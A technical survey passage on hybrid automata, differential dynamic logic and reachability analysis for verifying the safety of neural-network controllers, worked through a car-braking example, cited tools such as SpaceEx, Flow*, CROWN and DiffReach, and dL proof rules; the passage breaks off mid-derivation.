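# Hybrid automata and differential dynamic logic for systems with learned components

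## Hybrid systems, control loops and what a safety proof claims

A hybrid system is a system whose state changes both in discrete jumps and continuously along differential equations. Most examples are computer-controlled machines. A processor in a car decides many times a second whether to brake, and between decisions the car moves according to the laws of motion. Aircraft, trains and robots are also hybrid systems, as are some biological and chemical processes. Mistakes in these controllers can kill people, so since the 1990s researchers have built methods for proving that a mathematical model of the machine never enters a dangerous state. These methods were developed for controllers that people wrote as explicit rules. Engineers now also train neural networks, which contain no readable rules, to make the decisions.

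The *plant* is the physical system under control, described by differential equations. The *controller* reads the plant's state and sets some quantity in it, such as an acceleration. The two continually affect each other, and *closed-loop safety* is the safety of the combined system over time.

### A car and an obstacle

A car drives along a straight lane towards a fixed obstacle. Its distance from the obstacle is d and its speed is v, which is never negative. At least once every T seconds, the controller reads d and v and sets the acceleration a to either A, to speed up, or −B, to brake. Between decisions a stays constant, with d′ = −v and v′ = a, where the prime marks a rate of change over time. The car is safe as long as d ≥ 0. This example closely resembles the stop-sign car that *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) uses to teach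 the theorem prover KeYmaera.

A car that brakes at rate B from speed v needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and B = 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. If an obstacle is closer than that at this speed, the car will hit it whatever the controller does next, although it has not yet touched anything. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the same situation in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* to explain why checking only the next step is too weak. A state can be safe in itself even when no available action will keep the system safe.

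Accelerating needs more room still, because the controller may not get another turn for T seconds. In that time the car covers vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches speed v + AT, from which it must still be able to stop. Adding the two distances gives the condition for accelerating, which will go by the name G:

> G: d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

With A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the car at 20 m/s needs 54.35 metres. If it has between 40 and 54.35 metres, it can still stop, but only if it starts braking now. Quesel and colleagues point out that no fixed safety margin on top of the braking distance is large enough for every controller, though a fixed margin would be simpler.

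This controller is *time-triggered*, meaning it runs on a clock. An *event-triggered* controller would react at the exact instant the car reaches its last safe braking point. Platzer (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, describes a tradeoff in which event-triggered models are easy to verify while time-triggered ones are easy to build. To implement an event-triggered model faithfully, the car would need a sensor that measures continuously.

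### The car as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton is a finite graph whose vertices are *modes*. In *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, Henzinger gives each mode a *flow* condition, usually differential equations, and a *mode invariant*, which must hold for the system to stay in that mode. Each edge has a jump condition, which in practice consists of a *guard* (when the jump may happen) and a *reset* (which values change when it does). Some modes also have initial conditions.

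Henzinger's first example is a thermostat. In the mode Off the temperature x falls at rate 0.1x, and in the mode On it changes at rate 5 − 0.1x. The guard from Off to On is x < 19 and the mode invariant of Off is x ≥ 18, so the heater may come on at any point once the temperature is below 19 degrees, but must come on by 18.

The car's automaton has two circles, Accelerating and Braking. Both contain d′ = −v and t′ = 1, where t is a clock. Accelerating also contains v′ = A, and Braking also contains v′ = −B. Both have the mode invariant v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T, so neither mode can run for more than T seconds before the next jump. Each circle has one arrow to itself and one to the other circle. The arrows into Accelerating have the guard G, and those into Braking have no guard. Every arrow resets t to 0. The car starts in Braking, with any v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B).

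### The car as a hybrid program

A hybrid program describes the same system as text:

```
ctrl   ≡  (?G; a := A)  ∪  (a := −B)
plant  ≡  t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
car    ≡  (ctrl; plant)*
```

The whole language has only a handful of statements.

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | give x the value of e, instantly |
| x := * | give x any real number at all |
| ?F | go on if F is true, otherwise abandon this run |
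| x′ = e & Q | let x follow the differential equation for any length of time, while Q stays true |
| α; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α* | run α any number of times, including none |

The pattern (ctrl; plant)* recurs throughout the literature and repeats a control step followed by continuous motion. The star allows any number of repetitions, so the program covers trips of every length. The differential equation may stop early, so the time between controller runs can be shorter than T seconds but never longer. The model deliberately leaves these details open. The choice in ctrl likewise covers a driver who accelerates at every opportunity, one who always brakes, and every driver in between.

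Tests and evolution domains (the conditions after the &) need care because they remove runs from the model, and a proof doesn't cover the removed runs. A controller with an impossible test such as ?(a² < 0) is safe only because it has no runs. Quesel and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a cruise control must keep v at or below a set speed. If the modeller writes that limit into the plant's evolution domain, the proof succeeds even for a controller that always accelerates. The small car model above has a similar flaw. Once the car has stopped, no time can pass under braking, because v would fall below 0. Quesel and colleagues add a third choice, (?v = 0; a := 0), which lets the car stand still while time passes. The proof of d ≥ 0 works with or without this choice, since a stationary car cannot hit anything.

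### What the formula claims

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving what holds after every run, or after some run, of a hybrid program. The "box" formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α. The "diamond" formula ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. The safety claim for the car is

> init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

where safe is d ≥ 0 and init collects the assumptions: A, B and T are positive, v ≥ 0, and d ≥ v²/(2B). In words, if the car starts with room to stop, then no sequence of permitted choices, however long, takes it into the obstacle. Since both the loop and the differential equation can stop at any moment, "after every run" covers the states along the way too.

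A dL formula is *valid* if it is true in all states. Because A, B and T are symbols, one proof covers every car with positive values for them, but only as the car is modelled. A real car with worn brakes may behave in a way that no run of the model matches. Even a simulator can differ from the model. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found inconsistencies between the written specification of a highway-driving case study and the simulation environment that came with it.

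The diamond counterpart, init → ⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ d ≤ 1, means that some run brings the car within a metre of the obstacle. It is true with the numbers used so far, because G requires only 0.35 metres from a standstill and the car can creep forward in short bursts. If T increases to 2 seconds, G requires 5.6 metres from a standstill, so a car parked 3 metres away is never allowed to accelerate. The safety formula still holds for this car, but the diamond formula is false. Proving a box formula therefore does not show that a system is useful, which matters whenever somebody reports that a system is "verified safe".

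To prove a claim about a loop one needs an *invariant*: a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. It must also imply safety. The obvious candidate, d ≥ 0, fails, since a car one metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it and is about to break it. The condition v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B) works, and the proof is short. (A mode invariant is something else. The modeller imposes it on a mode as part of the model, while an invariant in this sense is something to prove.)

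A *control envelope* describes all control actions permitted in each state and is proved safe for every controller that obeys it. The two choices in ctrl already form a small envelope. A more permissive version replaces a := A with a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A), so that the controller may pick any acceleration in that range when G holds and must brake otherwise. The envelope doesn't specify which permitted action is best. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, identify this choice as a use for learning, since constant braking would be safe but a network can learn to balance braking against comfort or the wish not to fall behind.

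### No algorithm for all of them

The *reachability problem* is to determine whether any run of a given hybrid automaton reaches a given mode. To prove safety, we can add a mode called Crashed and show that no run reaches it.

*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998; first version 1995) identifies classes of hybrid automata for which an algorithm can decide reachability and classes for which none can. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, in which every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1. It is also decidable for *initialized rectangular automata*, in which each variable's rate may vary within a fixed interval, like a water level that rises by 1 to 3 centimetres a second. In these automata, no condition may compare variables with different rates, and a variable must take a new value whenever its interval changes. Adding one stopwatch,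 a clock that can pause, to a timed automaton is enough to make reachability undecidable. The proof encodes in the automaton a two-counter machine, a primitive computer whose only memory is two counters. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine halts, so none can decide reachability for these automata either.

The car lies outside the decidable class because the rate of d depends on v, and v keeps its value when the mode changes from Accelerating to Braking. Undecidability doesn't prevent a proof that this particular car is safe. It only rules out a single procedure that answers correctly for every system, so every general method has to give something up. Quesel and colleagues stress that the problem is not even semi-decidable, meaning that no program can eventually confirm every safe system, even if it is allowed to run forever on unsafe ones.

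Some tools over-approximate, meaning they compute a set larger than the true set of reachable states. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true one. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, and Kresse and colleagues state explicitly that failure to certify a controller does not mean it is unsafe. Theorem provers such as KeYmaera search for a proof automatically and need human help when the search fails. Other tools restrict the systems they accept. Uppaal, for example, accepts only timed automata and closely related models. Many tools combine these compromises and may still run forever on some inputs.

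### Neural networks in the loop

A *feed-forward neural network* is a function from a list of numbers to a list of numbers, computed in layers without loops or memory. Teuber and colleagues write one layer as x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = f(Wx⁽ᵏ⁾ + b), which multiplies the layer's input by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and then applies a fixed function f. In a *ReLU network*, f is max(0, x), which turns negative entries into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. For the car, the network would take d and v as input and output an acceleration. Training adjusts W and b until the car drives well by some measure.

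Every ReLU unit is either on or off, and once that pattern is fixed the whole network is a linear function. Each of these functions is elementary arithmetic, and the difficulty lies in how many there are. The networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have six layers of 50 units each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. An engineer can check the rule "accelerate only if G" against the formula for braking distance, symbol by symbol, but in a trained network no single weight stands for braking distance, and the rule, if there is one, is spread over all the weights. Teuber and colleagues call this reasoning "subsymbolic". Their theory represents a network as a hybrid program, but they consider networks of realistic size far beyond what the proof rules of dL were meant for.

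Specialised tools can analyse such networks, but they mostly check *open-loop properties*, which are conditions on a network's inputs and outputs alone, with no plant and no passage of time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the team behind the tool CORA gives the correct classification of noisy images as an open-loop example and a network that keeps a car at a safe distance over some time horizon as a closed-loop one. The competition tests open-loop properties.

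Suppose a tool proves a sensible-looking open-loop property for the car: whenever d ≤ 10 and v ≥ 10, the network brakes at full force. The car may still travel at 20 m/s until the obstacle is 10 metres away, brake as proved, and hit it at about 17 m/s.

The same thing happened with ACAS Xu, whose networks had become a standard benchmark for open-loop tools. One much-studied property requires a turn command whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks in a closed loop with the aircraft's motion. All their assumptions were favourable, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with each command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The analysis usually took less than a minute to find a near mid-air collision. In one case, the aircraft was already moving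 away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

An open-loop property can still ensure closed-loop safety if it already accounts for the physics. For the car, one such property requires that in every state with v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B), either the network outputs −B, or G holds and the output is between −B and A. This property involves only the network's inputs and outputs, but any network that satisfies it obeys the control envelope, and the proof about the envelope already covers the car's motion.

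There are four approaches to closed-loop safety. The first is to compute reachable sets by propagating a region of states through the network and the plant in turn, usually up to a time limit. The second is to prove safety in logic, which works without a time limit and suits envelopes (the sets of actions allowed in each state) far better than networks. The other two start from a proved envelope. The third is to check the network at runtime and replace any action that falls outside the envelope. The fourth is to check the network beforehand, on every input the invariant allows, and then let it control the plant without a monitor on its actions.

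## Computing all reachable states, from SpaceEx and Flow* to neural controllers

A reachability tool tracks a whole region of states through time. The user supplies a hybrid automaton, a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and normally a time limit. The tool then computes a *flowpipe*, a chain of sets that together enclose every run, and checks whether any of these sets intersects the unsafe set. Simulation cannot replace this because a finite number of runs always leaves out some starting states.

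The main attraction is that the process is automatic. Users don't have to find an invariant, which for the car meant knowing the formula for braking distance. The tool also analyses the actual network with its trained weights, so users don't have to design a separate envelope, and the network can pass even if nobody understands why it drives safely.

### Linear motion and support functions

SpaceEx, released in 2011, handles automata whose modes have linear differential equations, possibly with constants and bounded disturbances added. Both modes of the car have equations of this form. Under linear equations x′ = Ax, advancing time by a fixed step δ multiplies the state by the matrix e^(Aδ), so applying this matrix to a whole set of states gives the set reached δ later.

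Doing this only at times δ, 2δ, 3δ and so on is unsafe for hybrid systems. Frehse, Donzé and colleagues (2011) give the example of a bouncing ball in *Towards Efficient Set Representations in SpaceEx*. One computed set can lie above the ground and the next below it, so no set meets the guard "height = 0" and the computed ball never bounces. The first set therefore has to cover the whole interval from 0 to δ. In *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems Using Support Functions*, Le Guernic and Girard build it by enlarging the starting set's image after δ to allow for curved paths and disturbances, then taking the convex hull of the starting set and the enlarged image (the smallest convex set containing both). Each later set is the previous one multiplied by the matrix, plus an allowance for disturbances.

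Storing these sets is harder than it sounds. A box in 28 dimensions has about 268 million corners, so listing corners is hopeless. A *support function* records instead how far a set S extends in any given direction ℓ:

> ρ_S(ℓ) = the maximum of ℓ · x over all x in S

The operations above take very little computation in this form. For a matrix M, ρ_MS(ℓ) = ρ_S(Mᵀℓ). The support function of the sum of two sets is the sum of their support functions, and the support function of their convex hull is the larger of the two.

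Suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s² from between 50 and 52 metres away, at a speed between 19 and 20 m/s. Half a second later its distance is d − 0.5v + 0.625, where d and v are the old values. To find the smallest new distance, the tool maximises −d + 0.5v over the old set, which measures how far that set extends in the direction (−1, 0.5). The maximum is −50 + 10 = −40, so the car is still at least 40.625 metres away. The tool finds this bound without constructing the new set. Repeating the calculation in a few chosen directions gives a polyhedron that encloses the new set, and more directions give a tighter fit.

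*Zonotopes* are another compact representation. A zonotope consists of all points c + α₁g₁ + … + αᵣgᵣ, where c is the centre, the vectors gⱼ are its *generators*, and each αⱼ ranges from −1 to 1. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix means multiplying its centre and each generator by that matrix, and adding two zonotopes means adding their centres and pooling their generators. Althoff and Frehse describe zonotopes and support functions as the two most scalable representations for linear systems in *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*.

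Neither handles intersections well, but a jump requires one because only the states that satisfy the guard may take it. SpaceEx therefore switches to polyhedra to intersect the flowpipe with the guard, then applies the reset and starts a new flowpipe in the next mode. Many consecutive sets may meet the same guard. In a switched oscillator that Frehse and colleagues analysed, 57 sets could take the first jump, and each would have started a separate flowpipe. SpaceEx merges such sets into a few larger ones, which loses some accuracy. It stops when every newly computed state lies inside a set it has already explored, which may never happen.

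Frehse and colleagues also timed SpaceEx on a model of a helicopter and its controller, with 8 variables for the aircraft and 20 for the controller. An older way of enclosing the first time step took 200 seconds. Their improved version took 24 seconds, or 14 with variable time steps.

### Nonlinear motion and Taylor models

Air drag grows with the square of speed, so a car with drag is no longer linear and no single matrix moves it forward. Flow*, released in 2013, encloses nonlinear motion in *Taylor models*. A Taylor model of a function f is a polynomial p together with an interval I, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in some box. Sums and products of Taylor models are again Taylor models. For a product, the new interval is

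> B(p₂)·I₁ + B(p₁)·I₂ + I₁·I₂

where B(p) is an interval that contains all values of p on the box.

The function to enclose here is the solution of the differential equation, as a function of the starting state x₀ and the time t. Usually nobody has a formula for it. The *Picard operator* gets around this by taking a guess g at the solution of x′ = f(x) and returning a new one:

> P(g)(x₀, t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(x₀, s)) ds

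The true solution is the one function that P leaves unchanged. *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan) explains the method using the equation x′ = 1 + x², with x₀ between 0 and 0.5 and a time step of 0.1. The paper uses a polynomial of degree 4, but degree 2 is enough to do the step by hand.

The iteration starts with the guess x₀. The Picard operator returns x₀ + t + x₀²t, and dropping the term of degree 3 leaves p = x₀ + t. Repeating both steps gives the same p, so the polynomial is final.

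The error interval is found by guessing and checking. Here the first guess is I = [0, 0.1]. Applying the operator to p + I gives x₀ + t plus the integral of (x₀ + s + e)², where e is any number in I. The term in parentheses is at most 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the integral is at most 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049. The new interval, [0, 0.049], lies inside I, so the operator maps the enclosure p + I into itself, which proves that the enclosure contains the true solution. Repeating the check from [0, 0.049] shrinks the interval to [0, 0.0422].

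At t = 0.1 this gives x between 0.1 and 0.6422. This equation has a known exact solution, which ranges from 0.1003 to 0.6321. With degree 4, the polynomial alone is off by at most 0.002. The next time step starts from the Taylor model x₀ + 0.1 + [0, 0.0422], which still depends on the original x₀.

If the guessed interval fails the check, the tool can enlarge it, shorten the time step or raise the degree. Flow*, by Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, automates the last two choices. On a navigation benchmark with 14 modes, it took 567 seconds with fixed settings, 117 with adaptive steps and 61 with adaptive degrees. On a model of blood-glucose control in diabetic patients, the times were 1,655, 382 and 212 seconds. Flow* proved the safety properties of all eleven hybrid benchmarks for runs limited to a given time and number of jumps.

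Guards are hard to handle with Taylor models because the intersection of a Taylor model with a guard is generally not a Taylor model. Flow* first uses *domain contraction*, which discards starting states and times that cannot satisfy the guard. In the worked example with the guard x ≥ 0.6, t is at most 0.1 and the error is at most 0.0422, so only starting states above 0.457 can reach the guard. Since x₀ is at most 0.5, they can reach it only after time 0.057. Flow* keeps the same polynomial on this much smaller box of states and times. If the result is still too coarse, Flow* converts the Taylor model to a polyhedron or zonotope, intersects it with the guard, and converts the result back.

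### Putting a network in the loop

A neural controller is normally time-triggered, like the car's. It computes an output every δ seconds, and the plant receives that output until the next one. The analysis follows the same cycle:

1. Take the set that encloses the state at the sampling instant.
2. Bound the network's output u over that set.
3. Add u to the state as an extra variable with u′ = 0, so that it stays constant.
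4. Propagate the plant for δ seconds in small steps, check each piece against the unsafe set, and return to step 1.

Only step 2 is new. The problem is easier than before in one respect, because the controller acts at known times and there is no guard to cross.

The cycle also works for controllers that are not networks. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) analyse controllers that choose each action by running a few rounds of gradient descent on a cost function. They treat each round as a step of the system and carry Taylor models through it. They verified that a planar quadcopter and a cart balancing a pole reach a small box around their targets, for a range of starting states. For the cart, the formula for a single gradient component has 31,158 terms in its numerator, so finding an invariant by hand would probably be impractical.

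### Three ways to bound the output

The first method translates the network into a hybrid automaton, which the older tools can already analyse. *Verisig*, by Ivanov and Weimer (2018), uses the fact that the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) solves a quadratic differential equation. If y starts at ½ and follows y′ = z·y(1 − y) for one unit of artificial time, it ends at exactly σ(z). Evaluating a layer of sigmoid units thus becomes continuous motion. The network's automaton is then joined to the plant's, and an ordinary reachability tool can analyse the combination. Ivanov and Weimer tried the method on a controller from reinforcement learning and on a network that imitates a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by optimisation. The translation is exact, so all the error comes from the reachability tool, but it depends on the sigmoid and does not carry over to ReLU units.

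Another approach replaces the network with a polynomial. *ReachNN* (2019) fits a Bernstein polynomial to the network over the current set, bounds the difference between the two, and passes the result to Flow*. The fit treats the network as a function from inputs to outputs, so the type of activation function matters little, but high-dimensional inputs remained a problem. POLAR and its successor, *POLAR-Express* (2023), propagate polynomials through the network itself.

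The choice of polynomial matters more than one might expect. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, compared the largest errors of three kinds of polynomial for a sigmoid with inputs from −4 to 4:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
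| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.000000000058 |

The sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1, so the Taylor polynomial of degree 8 is already useless, and higher degrees are worse. The sigmoid becomes infinite at the complex points ±πi, so its Taylor series centred at 0 converges only for inputs within π of 0, and the input set here reaches 4. Chebyshev polynomials don't have this limit, and they fit the function over the whole interval rather than at its centre. Taylor polynomials work very well for narrow sets, which helps explain why every tool in the nonlinear category of the field's annual competition has used them in the last five years. In closed-loop tests by Xie and Alanwar, switching to Chebyshev polynomials changed some results from "unknown" to "proven". Their proofs cover a step-by-step approximation of the plant, and extending them to continuous motion would need an additional error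 bound.

CROWN, the third method, encloses the network between two linear functions of its input. Take a ReLU unit whose input z lies between −1 and 1. Its output, max(0, z), is always between z/2 and z/2 + ½. CROWN finds lines like these for every unit, then works backwards from the output, substituting one layer's bounds into the next until only the network's inputs remain. The result has the form

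> W₁x + b₁ ≤ network(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂

for every x in a given box. To get a number from the lower bound, one inserts the smallest value of each input with a positive coefficient and the largest value of each input with a negative one.

If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the box and tries again on the pieces, where fewer units are undecided. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once. CROWN's main advantages over polynomial methods are this speed and its ability to handle many kinds of unit.

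*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows that reachable sets can be computed exactly for ReLU networks. It uses *hybrid zonotopes*, in which some of the α's may only be −1 or 1 and linear equations link the α's. These two-valued variables can record whether each undecided ReLU is on or off. The sets require more computation as the number of these variables grows, so the user can limit that number, and the method then replaces the remaining units with convex enclosures.

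### Keeping the output tied to the state

A bound on the output can be perfectly accurate and still ruin the analysis. Consider a plant x′ = u with a network of two ReLU units that computes

> u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x)

This equals −x, so the network always pushes the state towards 0. The controller acts every half second, and in that time x becomes x + 0.5u, which is 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it ends up between −0.5 and 0.5.

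Using plain intervals, a tool correctly finds that u lies between −1 and 1, but then computes x + 0.5u as if x and u were unrelated. Its enclosure therefore includes the case x = 1 and u = 1, although the network outputs −1 when x is 1. The new set is [−1.5, 1.5], which is larger than the starting set.

With the linear bounds for ReLU units, u lies between −x − 0.5 and −x + 0.5. These bounds are looser for u alone, since they allow values up to 1.5, but they keep the dependence on x. Half of the x in x + 0.5u then cancels, leaving 0.5x plus an error between −0.25 and 0.25. The new set is [−0.75, 0.75], which is wider than the true set but still shrinks, as the true set does.

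After ten control steps, the true state is within 0.001 of zero. The linear method gives a bound of about 0.056, and plain intervals give about 58. Nearly every feedback controller relies on this kind of cancellation, because its output is meant to counteract the state. An analysis that doesn't track how the output depends on the state will often give bounds so wide that they rule out almost nothing, even for a stable system.

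### CROWN bounds inside Taylor models

Earlier tools, including CROWN-Reach (2024), had already combined CROWN with Flow*-style flowpipes. Shen and Chou (2026) write in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* that these tools typically converted the Taylor model to plain intervals before bounding the network, which lost the dependence at every control step. They also criticize POLAR for this, which seems less fair, since carrying polynomials through the network is a way to preserve dependence.

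Their own tool, DiffReach, makes the two representations match. It mostly uses linear Taylor models, which have the form c + Az plus an interval, where z stands for the starting state and time. It also forces CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, as they did in the ReLU example above. The bounds then form a linear Taylor model, so the plant calculation can use them directly. Simple polynomials of fixed size also suit graphics processors.

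Shen and Chou ran all their experiments on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. DiffReach took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 state variables. For six quadrotors coupled by spring-like forces, with 72 variables in total, it took 0.20 seconds to cover 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each. The computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as those from 100,000 simulated runs, which can only underestimate the true sets. The results were less tight for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 variables, where the computed range of the hand in one direction was 1.23, against 0.63 in simulation. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the computed range to 0.90, and the computation still took only 0.39 seconds. Shen and Chou do not describe a neural controller in either of these two larger experiments, which test how the method scales.

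They did test a neural controller on the single quadrotor, and there the enclosures became looser over time. At the basic horizon, the median computed volume was 1.9 times the simulated volume. At five times that horizon, it was 18.6 times the simulated volume, excluding the 42% of cases in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces along the three rotation angles cut the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases to 24%.

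A more ambitious remedy is to train networks that are easier to analyse. DiffReach is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the size of the reachable set. Shen and Chou add that size to the training loss. The resulting networks had much tighter reachable sets, and they predicted and tracked only slightly worse than ordinary ones. Using models trained this way, a planner on a real robot arm recomputed reachable sets about ten times a second while the arm pushed a T-shaped object around an obstacle. If the numerical code is correct, the planner's guarantees hold for the learned model of the object's motion. Extending them to the real object would require a bound on the model's error.

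## Proving safety in differential dynamic logic

Reachable sets tend to get looser over time because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. A proof in dL avoids this accumulated error because it doesn't step through time. It breaks the safety formula into simpler formulas until only statements about real numbers remain. Quantifier elimination, a procedure that removes "for all" and "there exists" from such statements, then decides whether they are true.

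*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages of proving safety in differential dynamic logic. The reasoning is exact even for nonlinear motion, covers unlimited time, and uses symbols in place of numbers, so one theorem applies to many systems. The paper contrasts this with a predator-prey benchmark from the 2025 competition for reachability tools, where the aim was to cover 3.64 units of time.

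### Taking the program apart

dL has an axiom for each kind of statement in a hybrid program. The sign ↔ means that both sides are true in exactly the same states.

```
assignment   [x := e] P(x)   ↔   P(e)
any value    [x := *] P      ↔   ∀x P
test         [?F] P          ↔   (F → P)
sequence     [α; β] P        ↔   [α][β] P
choice       [α ∪ β] P       ↔   [α] P ∧ [β] P
loop         [α*] P          ↔   P ∧ [α][α*] P
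```

A proof uses these axioms from left to right. The choice axiom splits a proof about two options into one proof for each. The test axiom lets the proof assume F, since runs that fail the test don't count. In the sequence axiom, the formula [β]P describes exactly what must hold between α and β. In Hoare logic, an older logic for ordinary programs, somebody has to guess or compute that condition (Platzer 2012, *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*).

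The loop axiom is different because it doesn't eliminate the loop. Applying it N times checks only N rounds, but the car's trip may have any number. The proof therefore uses induction, through the *loop rule*: if J → [α]J is valid, then so is J → [α*]J. The formula J is called the invariant.

For the car, J is v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2Bd, which is the condition for having room to stop, written without a fraction. The proof has three parts:

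1. The car starts in J. This is immediate, because init contains both conditions.
2. J implies d ≥ 0. Since v² is never negative and B is positive, d cannot be negative.
3. One round of the loop preserves J, which means that J → [ctrl; plant] J is valid.

Only the third part takes work. The axioms for sequence, choice, test and assignment reduce it to two formulas:

```
braking:        J      →  [t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = −B, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}] J
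accelerating:   J ∧ G  →  [t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = A,  t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}] J
```

So far, the only thing anybody had to invent was J. What remains is continuous motion.

### Derivatives instead of solutions

If a differential equation has a known solution, dL can replace the equation with that solution and a "for all t ≥ 0". This can uncover a missing assumption. Suppose we try to prove that a braking car never hits the obstacle, assuming only that d ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 at the start. After t seconds the distance is d − vt + Bt²/2. Quantifier elimination turns "this is at least 0 for all t ≥ 0" into v² ≤ 2Bd. Platzer's survey finds the missing condition this way and notes that braking avoids the obstacle if and only if it holds.

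Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, and others have solutions that make the arithmetic undecidable. Even the simple rotation x′ = y, y′ = −x has sines and cosines in its solution.

*Differential invariants* prove properties of differential equations without solving them. Let e′ be the rate of change of an expression e, computed by differentiating e and substituting the right-hand sides of the differential equations. If e ≥ 0 at the start and e′ ≥ 0 everywhere in the evolution domain, then e ≥ 0 throughout the motion. For the rotation, x² + y² changes at rate 2xy + 2y(−x) = 0, so a point that starts outside a circle around the origin stays outside it.

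This rule settles braking in one line. While the car brakes, 2Bd − v² changes at rate

> 2B(−v) − 2v(−B) = 0

so it keeps its initial value, which J guarantees is at least 0. The other half of J, v ≥ 0, is already in the evolution domain.

A proof that e′ ≥ 0 cannot assume e ≥ 0, even though the loop rule assumes J while checking a round. Platzer gives a counterexample with x′ = 1, y′ = y and e = −(x − y)². Here e ≥ 0 holds only where x = y, and e′ is 0 at those points, so the check would succeed. But from x = y = 0, x grows while y stays at 0, so e becomes negative immediately.

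Acceleration is harder, because 2Bd − v² now changes at rate −2(A + B)v, which is negative whenever the car is moving. The car is using up its safety margin, and the question is whether it can use up too much before the next control decision. In this case the equations are easy to solve. After t seconds the speed is v + At and the distance is d − vt − At²/2, where d and v are the starting values. Substituting these into 2Bd − v² gives

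> 2Bd − v² − (A + B)(At² + 2vt)

The last term grows with t, and t is at most T. The car therefore still has room to stop at the end of the interval, and at every moment before it, if

> 2Bd ≥ v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2vT)

Dividing by 2B gives G, the condition for accelerating. This completes the proof.

With A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s², T = 0.1 s and v = 20 m/s, the condition is d ≥ 42.814 metres, compared with 54.35 metres for T = 0.5 s. A controller that reacts five times as fast can therefore let the car accelerate 11.5 metres closer to the obstacle. The same proof covers both values because T is a symbol in it. The threshold has no slack, because a car that accelerates from 42.814 metres away has exactly its stopping distance left after 0.1 seconds.

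### Differential cuts and ghosts

The acceleration case also has a proof that doesn't solve the equations, which matters for motion that nobody can solve. It uses the quantity

> M = 2Bd − v² − (A + B)(A(T − t)² + 2v(T − t))

M is the value that 2Bd − v² would have at time T if the car kept accelerating at A until then. At t = 0, M ≥ 0 is equivalent to G. During acceleration the derivative of M is 0, so M ≥ 0 is a differential invariant.

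A *differential cut* then adds M ≥ 0 to the evolution domain. This removes no runs, because the proof has already shown that every run satisfies M ≥ 0. The mistake in the cruise-control example was to add a condition to the domain without proving it. In the new domain, t ≤ T, v ≥ 0 and M ≥ 0 all hold. M is 2Bd − v² minus a term that cannot be negative, so 2Bd − v² ≥ 0, and J follows.

A differential cut is a lemma about a system's continuous motion. In ordinary first-order logic, lemmas make proofs shorter but don't make more formulas provable. Platzer's survey reports that differential cuts do make more formulas provable, because some true properties of differential equations can't be proved by differential invariants alone.

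Even with cuts, differential invariants cannot prove some simple properties. A coasting car with v′ = −v slows down in proportion to its speed but never quite stops, so v > 0 should be an invariant. However, v′ is negative when v > 0, and Platzer and Tan (2019) note in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* that differential invariants and cuts cannot prove this property.

A *differential ghost* is an extra variable that exists only in the proof. Here we add z with z′ = z/2. The product vz² then changes at rate

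> −vz² + 2vz(z/2) = 0

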